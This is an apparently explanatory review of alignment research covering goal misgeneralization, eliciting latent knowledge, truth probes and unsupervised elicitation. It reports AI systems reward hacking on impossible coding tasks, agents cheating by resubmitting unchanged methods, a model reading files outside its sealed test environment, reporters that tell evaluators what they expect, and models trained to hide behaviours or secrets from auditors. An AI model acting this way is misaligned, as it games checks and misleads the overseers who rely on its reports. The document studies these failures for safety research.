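Recent evidence from a very different setting suggests that the amount of data may matter less than how developers use it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small language model, which was scored on benchmarks.

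Chen and colleagues found the size of the training set in 1,449 of the agents' write-ups. For seven of the ten failures, size had almost no correlation with score (between −0.12 and +0.11). The exceptions were power seeking, hallucination and reward hacking.

| Failure | Correlation between size and score | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power seeking | +0.64 | The worst tenth of methods averaged 286 examples and the best tenth 530 |
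| Hallucination | +0.66 | The worst and best tenths differed in size by only about 4% |
| Reward hacking | +0.44 | Based on 34 methods, with very uncertain averages |

Chen and colleagues stress that this is not a scaling experiment. A scaling experiment would vary only the data, but these methods also differed in their objectives, filtering and settings. The agents could see earlier scores, so they may have used more data where a method needed it, which would hide the benefit of more data. Most methods for a given failure also used similar amounts of data. Even if the √log M formula applied here, going from 300 examples to 600 would bring only about a seventh of the gain from going from 600 to 300,000. Differences between methods could easily hide an effect that small.

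Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. A small set of examples can apparently improve a model's behaviour a lot when developers already know which failures to target. But the search for training data optimized the score on this same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples are enough to align a model.

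### Reward hacking in 2026 models

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely with the situation. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of coding problems that have no honest solution, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45%. In their study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

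Rates in ordinary use are much lower. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sealed test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

These figures are consistent with one another. An impossible problem is a distinguishing situation, because a model can pass the tests only by doing something other than the task. Most ordinary requests have an honest solution, so a model gains much less by cheating on them. Monitoring also counts only the cheating it detects.

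An instruction not to hack lowered Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20%. The model could evidently tell hacking from honest work in many of these cases, so not knowing the difference doesn't explain all of its hacking. On impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, a similar instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%).

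## Goal misgeneralization

A model can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives in training is correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simulated mouse that earns a point for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese usually lies in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn either to go to the cheese, as its designers intend, or to go to the corner.

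The fix depends on how many training mazes have the cheese somewhere else. If none do, the rewards don't distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and which one the agent learns depends on its inductive bias. If a few do, the rewards distinguish the goals, but an agent trained in the ordinary way may still learn the wrong one. If many do, it usually learns to find the cheese.

### When no training situation distinguishes the goals

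CoinRun was the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain the problem. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a network that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained networks missed it less often, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level during training, so the coin had some influence on their behavior.

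Moving a few coins helped in CoinRun, but varying one feature of training can still leave the goal ambiguous in other ways. In a different experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line that appeared at random places in a maze, so no fixed place could serve as a proxy. When they then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered. A training situation can therefore distinguish only some goals from one another.

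Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some with one goal and some with two in succession, then gave them new choices between pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when the second goal was unrelated to them.

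Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history. Inductive bias therefore isn't arbitrary, at least in small mazes, but the conflicting results on colour and shape suggest that developers can't assume one system will have the same bias as another.

#### Underspecification

Chance can also determine which solution a model learns when several fit the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new examples of the same kind. One of its examples is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal little except this growth rate.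 If it is 0.1, people might stay infectious for 5 days with a transmission rate of 0.3, or for 20 days with a rate of 0.15. In the standard model, about 6% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two cases, but more precise early counts would barely help.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

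Retraining a model with new random seeds is a useful test for missing information in its training data. If the copies behave differently in a new situation, the data probably didn't determine that behaviour. But matching behaviour doesn't show that the data was sufficient, because the copies may share an inductive bias. The CoinRun networks consistently ran to the right across seeds, although their training levels fitted both that goal and the goal of reaching the coin.

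The copies may also agree because the data favour the wrong solution. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may have reflected information that wasn't in the photograph, in which case the most accurate model on the training data would have had to use them. More data of the same kind would strengthen the classifier's reliance on the marks.

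#### Examples without rewards

Developers may have plenty of pictures of mazes with the cheese elsewhere, but no rewards for them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ask when such examples help. Their learner gets labelled examples from one setting and unlabelled examples from another, and has to predict the labels in the second. They consider three assumptions:

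- The inputs in the two settings are distributed similarly.
- Some rule from a limited set does well in both settings.
- The correct label for any given input is the same in both settings.

The first two assumptions together are enough for learning, but the last can't replace either of them. With the last and only one of the first two, there are problems where every learner, however many examples it gets, has at least a 50% chance of mislabelling at least half of new examples under one of the possible labellings.

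The theorem is about yes-or-no labels, but its two-worlds proof also applies to the maze. In one world "go to the cheese" works everywhere, and in the other "go to the corner" does, so the second assumption holds in both. The third assumption also holds, because the reward rule never changes. But the new mazes look different from the training mazes, and pictures of them don't show which rule the designers wanted.

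Using the unlabelled examples more cleverly can make the results worse. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the training labels are "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" above 0.9. The learner must pick a single cut-off, saying "yes" below it and "no" above. It picks 0.7, which gets 90% of the training examples right. If all the new inputs are above 0.9, a popular method gives more weight to training examples in that range, which moves the cut-off to 1. The learner's answers on the new inputs then go from all wrong to all right if the correct label is "yes", but the reverse happens if it is "no". Ben-David and colleagues show how to interleave the training inputs with the new ones so that the training labels are consistent with either case.

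Stronger assumptions make learning possible, but it may still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled.

### When a few situations distinguish the goals

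If 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, the chance that n random mazes include at least one of these is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance reaches 95% at about 300 mazes, so the learner soon has data that show which goal is right.

A mouse trained to find cheese in mazes may learn to go to the corner instead, even if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the mouse's average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the 99% of mazes where the cheese is there, and loses at most one point in each of the others. Its average is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible, so training can stop without correcting it. If the cheese is always elsewhere after deployment, this mouse might never find it.

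Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general. If the share of distinguishing situations is no larger than the optimization error, some policy that training can accept pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. Its average loss there is greater than

share of distinguishing situations in deployment × minimum loss from pursuing the proxy in one of them

The theorem shows only that ordinary training can fail this way. Whether it does depends on inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

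The same arithmetic shows why a larger share of distinguishing mazes helps. Their contribution to the overall shortfall is their share times their average loss, so their average loss is at most the optimization error divided by their share.

| Share of distinguishing mazes | Largest average loss in them that an error of 0.02 allows |
| --- | --- |
| 2% or less | 1 |
| 4% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.04 |

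If a large enough share of the training mazes distinguish a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that ignores it, ordinary training can't produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. The same holds in deployment if the new mazes resemble those training mazes. If the share is small, the failure comes from making poor use of the information in those mazes, so training for longer can help by reducing the optimization error.

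Ordinary training can also leave a mouse seeking the corner when the data shows that the corner is the wrong goal. Suppose walls cut off the cheese but leave the corner open. A mouse that reaches the corner earns nothing, which proves that the designers don't reward reaching it. But every policy scores zero in this maze, so maximizing average reward doesn't favor any of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls training ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both, and proves that such training may lead to goal misgeneralization. Adding the walled-off maze would remove the ambiguity by this definition, because only some policies reach the corner, but ordinary training still wouldn't steer the mouse away from the corner.

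### Training on the worst cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing worst-case regret instead. The mouse's regret in a maze is the gap between its expected reward and the best expected reward achievable there. An adversary chooses the mix of mazes with the highest regret, and the mouse is trained to minimize that regret. The adversary doesn't need to know which proxy the mouse has learned. If the mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is high in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary chooses those.

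The guarantee follows in three steps.

1. A mouse that takes the shortest path to the cheese in every maze has no regret anywhere. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. If training gets within 0.02 of this minimum, the mouse's average regret is at most 0.02 for every mix of mazes the adversary could choose.
3. The mazes in deployment are one such mix, so the mouse loses at most 0.02 on average there, however rare they were in the original training data.

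The guarantee weakens if the mouse can't see the whole maze. Two mazes might then look the same but require opposite moves, so some regret is unavoidable. If the worst mix has more unavoidable regret than deployment does, nothing in training pushes the mouse's loss in deployment below the worst mix's level.

An adversary that minimized reward instead of maximizing regret would pick mazes where no mouse can reach the cheese. In tests of this method, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's picks in most runs, and the mice failed to learn even the ordinary mazes.

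#### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, with two methods that approximate the worst-case approach. Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does this too, but also makes small changes to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could add a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but could not move the cheese.

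| Grid world | Rewarded goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Ordinary training used 200 million steps in the first of these worlds, enough for roughly 1.5 million mazes of 128 steps each. When 1% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, the mouse would have seen about 15,000 of them, and it still learned the wrong goal. With either regret-based method, it learned the right goal at that share. When ACCEL could calculate each level's regret exactly, it succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

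The method did much worse when it had to estimate regret by comparing the mouse's latest score on a level with its best score there so far. In the keys and chests world, this version did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the mouse rarely gets a high score by chance. The method then underestimates how much better the mouse could have done and provides too little training on the levels where it is most needed. Some of the mice trained to find cheese also failed to reach it in certain positions.

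Longer training helped only a little. In the dish world, at a share of 0.1%, agents given ordinary training gradually learned the right goal when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

Inductive bias made a large difference in the same world. The researchers had recorded the dish's position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's position only once. When they recorded each once, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small shares. The extra copies added no information about which goal was right, but they made ordinary training much more likely to settle on the dish. They affected the regret-based methods far less.

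#### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee assumes that once developers or the adversary find a distinguishing situation, developers can train the model in it. This is realistic for a maze, where a program can put the cheese anywhere. But a simulator of hospitals or power grids might leave out the situations that matter.

Worst-case training also assumes that the reward is correct in those situations. Suppose a bug gives the mouse two points for walking into a certain wall. A mouse that goes to the cheese would then have high regret in mazes with that wall, so the adversary would select those mazes and training would teach the mouse to exploit the bug. Worst-case training can therefore reduce goal misgeneralization while making reward hacking worse if the reward is least reliable in rare situations.

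### How language models generalize

A language model's training examples can fit many descriptions of how it should behave. Recent experiments test what a model learns beyond the task in its examples, though most don't set two known goals against each other as the maze experiment does.

Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, and training on outdated bird names can give it a 19th-century persona. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases automatically in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They produced 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause one of eight target behaviours in other contexts. Leading AI models predicted these side effects better than people did, so a developer who only reads the data may miss what a model will learn from it.

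In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models to show one of 24 traits, then measured the others. Across their methods, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the target trait. Fine-tuning on 50 examples of cooperative answers made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The examples encouraged helping but apparently didn't make clear enough when not to help.

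The training method mattered too. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned different models, the side effects in one model predicted those in another with a correlation of 0.71. Side effects of reinforcement learning predicted those of fine-tuning less well, with a correlation of 0.42. This comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because fine-tuning used written examples and reinforcement learning used scores. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of only about 0.35, so training another model was a better guide to side effects than asking Claude to predict them.

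*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. For each pair of domains, it found a consistent relationship between how strongly a model showed a trait in the domain it was trained on and how strongly it showed that trait in the other. When training updated the whole network, a straight line explained 97% of the variation across models and settings after a standard rescaling. The two results are compatible because the side effects of a new dataset may be hard to guess, but developers can estimate them in other models once they have measured them in a few.

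The study also restricted training to certain layers of the network. Updating only the first three layers spread the trait to other domains more than updating only the last three. Training the later layers could teach the behaviour in its own domain without spreading unsafe behaviour to others. A better algorithm can therefore limit unwanted generalization if developers already know what they want to prevent.

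### Remedies when the data leave the goal open

#### New environments

Developers can create situations that distinguish the goals. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese, it learned the right goal, even though the cheese was in the corner of every maze in the original training data. The new mazes provided the missing information only because the reward program could score them. They are a new kind of data, like observations of people in a second environment, which can reveal more about what those people want.

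The method still depends on which changes developers allow. If they let the adversary move the cheese but never change its colour, a mouse could learn to pursue anything yellow. New environments are the most reliable remedy for an ambiguity that someone has thought of or that the allowed changes happen to cover.

#### Asking for help

An agent can also ask what its designers want when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and coauthors on agents that can give up some reward to consult an expert. The two-worlds argument does not apply to such agents. Suppose an agent loses one point for pursuing the wrong goal and 0.1 for asking a question. An agent that asks whenever the goals conflict loses 0.1 in both worlds, while one that never asks loses at least 0.5 on average in one of them.

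The agent has to notice when it should ask, which it could do by comparing several copies of a model trained with different seeds and asking when they disagree. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of classifiers disagreed on about 25% of standard test images and 51% of images of the same kinds of object in less usual settings. But copies that share an inductive bias may all make the same mistake. If all the CoinRun networks in a group run to the right, comparing them would give no warning that the coin had moved. Detecting unusual inputs might work better, but every new maze is unusual in some way, and an agent that asks about all of them would be of little use.

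#### Stating the goal in language

Telling the agent to "get the cheese" adds information that the rewards lack. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2023 thesis by Starace that used written task descriptions to steer inductive bias towards the intended goal. For this to work, the agent must already know what the words mean. If it learned the word "cheese" only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, it could just as well take the word to mean the corner. A language model has an advantage because its training text uses the word in many other contexts.

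There is good evidence that a written instruction can change what a language model learns from the same examples. In inoculation prompting, developers add an explicit request for an unwanted trait to the training prompt, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) finds that the model shows the trait less in ordinary use. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining away the training signal. Suppose a model writes insecure code 1% of the time normally and 50% of the time when the prompt asks for it. To make insecure code nearly certain, training has to raise the natural logarithm of its probability by about 4.6 without the instruction but only 0.7 with it. The instruction accounts for most of the behaviour, so training needs to change the model's general character less.

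An instruction helps only if developers can name the relevant behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* found that the prompt had to describe the trait accurately, and its experiments covered only fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning. An inoculated model might also have learned to show the trait when given a similar instruction. Stating the goal is the easiest of these remedies, but developers still need to test the model in new situations to check that it has understood the goal as intended.

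## Eliciting what a model knows

A model can learn what is happening and still report it falsely to people. Christiano and colleagues study this problem by imagining an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI has two parts. A predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions keep thieves out, but others might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

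The predictor has to account for such tricks, so Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on scenes they can label with confidence, hoping it would also answer truthfully about scenes they can't.

### Two reporters with the same score

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

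- The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's internal state that correspond to human concepts, and reports what they show. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, this reporter checks the points inside the vault for a diamond.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

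| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief carries it out in full view | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief leaves a picture with visible edges | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief leaves a perfect picture | Stolen | Safe |

People can correctly label the first three scenes, but a million more like them would not distinguish the two reporters. That would require correct labels for scenes like the last one. The predictor's internal state may contain the answer, but the labels people can give don't show which part of that state the reporter should read.

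Everyone wants the direct translator here, whereas the designers in CoinRun might have wanted either goal. An algorithm that always chose the direct translator would therefore never be wrong, so the two-worlds argument doesn't rule out such an algorithm. Building one is difficult because a direct translator is only one setting of a network's weights, and nobody has a test that reliably recognizes it.

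*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable, whether or not it is true. Suppose evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training method doesn't favour any one of the AIs that earn the highest possible reward in training over the others. The paper's theorem shows that the method can then produce an AI that predicts the evaluators' verdict instead of answering honestly, not that it will. The theorem assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the AI or otherwise favour honest reporters.

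Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every AI that matches the labels as well as possible is a human simulator. For example, if people mislabel 2% of scenes in a predictable way, a truthful reporter agrees with 98% of the labels, while the human simulator agrees with all of them. By the Bayesian formula in the first section, enough such labels favour the simulator even if the truthful reporter is simpler.

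### Labels for harder scenes

Some proposals would supply part of the missing information. Developers could install more cameras that watch one another. They could also have a trusted person operate the vault, find a way to fool other people, and label the resulting scene. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses, and the operator exploits number 9 while an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. The operator labels the scene "stolen", so a reporter that simulates the observer would answer incorrectly.

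Such labels rule out one simulator but leave a better one, which simulates a person who patiently checks all 100 weaknesses. This simulator would fail only when the AI exploits something that people don't understand, such as an obscure effect in the camera's memory chips. AI assistants could explain such effects to the people who label scenes, perhaps through debate, which the next section discusses. Christiano and colleagues reply that discovering the effects through training might take far less compute than explaining them. They suggest, for example, that a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than one that predicts how proteins fold.

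In a more ambitious proposal, people would adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage and use it to label scenes. But that model may have no part that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people wouldn't know how to use it to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues call such a gap between an AI's concepts and people's an ontology mismatch. They have no procedure that would always find the right translation, though they think people might recognize it once they saw it.

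### Preferences among reporters

Other proposals keep the same labels and penalize properties that the human simulator is likely to have, so that training picks the direct translator when both fit the data. These penalties are deliberate inductive biases, and Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each.

| What training penalizes | Why this might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
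| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity | It needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The dictionary grows with the predictor, but the model of a person doesn't |
| Computation | It can reuse the predictor's work | Human reasoning about the training scenes may be cheap to imitate |
| Reliance on the predictor's final steps | It can read off the theft before the predictor has worked out the footage | A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it is clear that people will think so |
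| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor, while the simulator needs only footage | A simulator can give nonsense answers unless it recognizes its own predictor |
| Inconsistent answers across scenes | The simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | A reporter can learn to look consistent |

Suppose a description of human reasoning takes 10 million bits. If the dictionary that translates the predictor's concepts into human ones takes one million, the complexity penalty favors the direct translator. If the predictor's concepts are so foreign that the dictionary takes 50 million, the penalty favors the simulator, and the labels can't correct this because both reporters fit them.

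Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about the computation penalty, because well-chosen training scenes might make human reasoning take a lot of computation to imitate. They also say their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive. These checks add a little information, since people judge how answers fit together across unlabelled scenes, but the checks don't supply the correct answer for any one scene.

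The Alignment Research Center, which published Christiano and colleagues' report, later offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that uses pairs of scenes with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer to both, so training would reward reporters whose answers differ. A reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers with an irrelevant fact the camera misses, such as the weather outside.

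### Searching for truth without labels

If a network already represents what is true, a method might find that representation without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for this purpose. They turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for each. They subtract the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for "no", so that the final word itself stands out less. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, then gives each statement a probability of being true. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

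loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min{p(yes), p(no)}]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so a probe that always answers 50% would have no loss without the second term. The second term raises that probe's loss to 0.25, while a probe that gives 90% to "yes" and 20% to "no" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups of answers is true, so Burns and colleagues scored it by whichever choice was more accurate. When prompts began with wrong answers to other questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations evidently held correct answers that the model didn't give.

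Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) object in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nothing in the loss is specific to truth. For any property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. With 20 questions, there are more than a million ways to assign the answers, all with zero loss.

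A simple probe can't express most of these assignments, so which one it learns depends on what is prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues showed that this doesn't have to be truth. They asked a language model, Chinchilla, whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. CCS's accuracy fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe identified the added word perfectly. When they instead added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe learned to predict her opinion.

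In a subtler version, the prompt only described Alice's general views. Nearly half of the probes learned her opinion on the questions these views affected, though they differed only in their random starting values. By the seed test from the previous section, this suggests that the data didn't determine what a probe would learn. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion is also a simple version of the human simulator, because it is right only when she is.

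### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across a whole dataset. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. It maximizes

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − number of contradictions

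where α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives each of 100 labels a 90% chance given the others, the sum is about −11, and if it gives each a 60% chance, the sum is about −51. The second part is there because calling every statement true would also make the labels easy to predict. It counts contradictions such as two different answers to the same sum that are both marked correct.

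Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the search proceeds step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most probable given the existing ones.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

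Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the resulting labels. On school mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. When the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written, the fine-tuned models reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. The team also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average, it matched an assistant trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. A production reward model scored both assistants, so this test could have missed errors that such models share.

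The method needs no new labels, but it relies on concepts, such as correctness, that the model has already learned from people's writing during pretraining. It can't recover a preference that this writing doesn't reveal. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

A few labels can help the search find the intended concept. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used the method to predict survey answers from different countries. For Nigeria, four human labels on the questions where the method was least confident raised accuracy by more than thirty percentage points, from about 50%. Nigeria was one of the method's three worst cases, so part of the rise may have been luck. Still, if the search has found a coherent but unintended concept, a few examples that distinguish it from the intended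 one could plausibly redirect the search.

#### Tests without convenient data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard datasets make unsupervised elicitation methods look better than they are. They tested CCS, related probes and a method in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had studied such methods in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* as simpler alternatives to coherence maximization. The relabelling method is about as accurate as coherence maximization and takes much less compute.

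Canavan and colleagues added distractions to mathematics problems. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than five percentage points, and a change of tense by less than two. But when a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten points. Nearly every method sorted political statements by their political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were true.

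In the second test, methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. The score is the chance that a random safe example ranks above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. In the last test, the researchers mixed mathematics with political claims that have no agreed answer. The methods were almost as confident about the politics as about the mathematics.

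Combining several methods helped only in some cases. Developers might not notice when these methods fail, because they would use them where nobody has correct labels to check the results against.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Christiano and colleagues started with training on easy questions, and this approach produced one encouraging result in these tests. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to rank the computer commands. It scored 0.87 on a language model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Number comparisons seem unlikely to teach a probe about malicious code, so the larger model probably represents something like truth similarly in both subjects.

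Other results conflict on how well training on easy data prepares models for hard tests. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes earlier work by Hase and colleagues in which models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard data. It also cites studies in which hard examples brought much larger gains. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that training on easy data doesn't work well when the easy and hard data differ too much.

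Even the favourable results don't distinguish between the two reporters. People supplied the correct answers for most benchmarks, so a model that simulates a well-informed expert would get the hard questions right too. Telling the reporters apart requires questions that would fool the expert but whose answers the researchers know some other way.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good each evaluator is, then asking it after training to answer for an ideal evaluator. Labels from evaluators of different quality add information because they show how judgements change as evaluators learn more. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so a model that responds to this request with its best estimate of the truth fits the data just as well as one that answers as it would for the best evaluator it has seen.

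*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes another proposal, which is to mark verified measurements, proofs and program results in the training data as facts, and record everything else as claims that someone made. The claim "the diamond is safe" then comes with a separate hidden variable for whether the diamond really is safe, so developers can ask about the fact instead of what people would say. The design assumes that one underlying fact helps explain what many sources claim. This assumption is less helpful if all the sources are wrong for the same reason.

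### Probes for truth and lies

A probe trained on labeled data can test whether a model represents truth the same way across topics. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, worked on four for Llama 2 13B, and worked on all six for the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B.

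Other studies found much less agreement between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and didn't transfer reliably. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple true-or-false probes across 16 models tracked a mix of truth and accidental features of the data. More varied training data may help, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which probes trained on one task failed on others but did better after training on more than 40 datasets.

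Perfect scores can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie detector on 12 history facts, and the detector perfectly separated lies from honest answers in geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt that set up a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the detector may have learned to recognize the game instead of the lies. More facts with the same two prompts would not settle this, but lies told for other reasons would.

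*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. Role-play is a useful test because it separates saying something false from trying to deceive. The probes differed mainly in their training data, and the largest set had 129,776 responses. The paper's title refers to role-play failures and spurious correlations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is more positive, reporting that its probes can catch deception that a model doesn't put into words.

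### Models with planted secrets

Researchers can get around the lack of correct answers by training a model to hide a secret they chose. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) did this with three families of models, using secrets such as a keyword or the user's gender. Many of the techniques it tested, including some that inspect activations, substantially improved auditors' chances of finding the secret.

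In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator tried to discover it with different sets of tools, and the most effective sets used other models to write varied prompts. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder.

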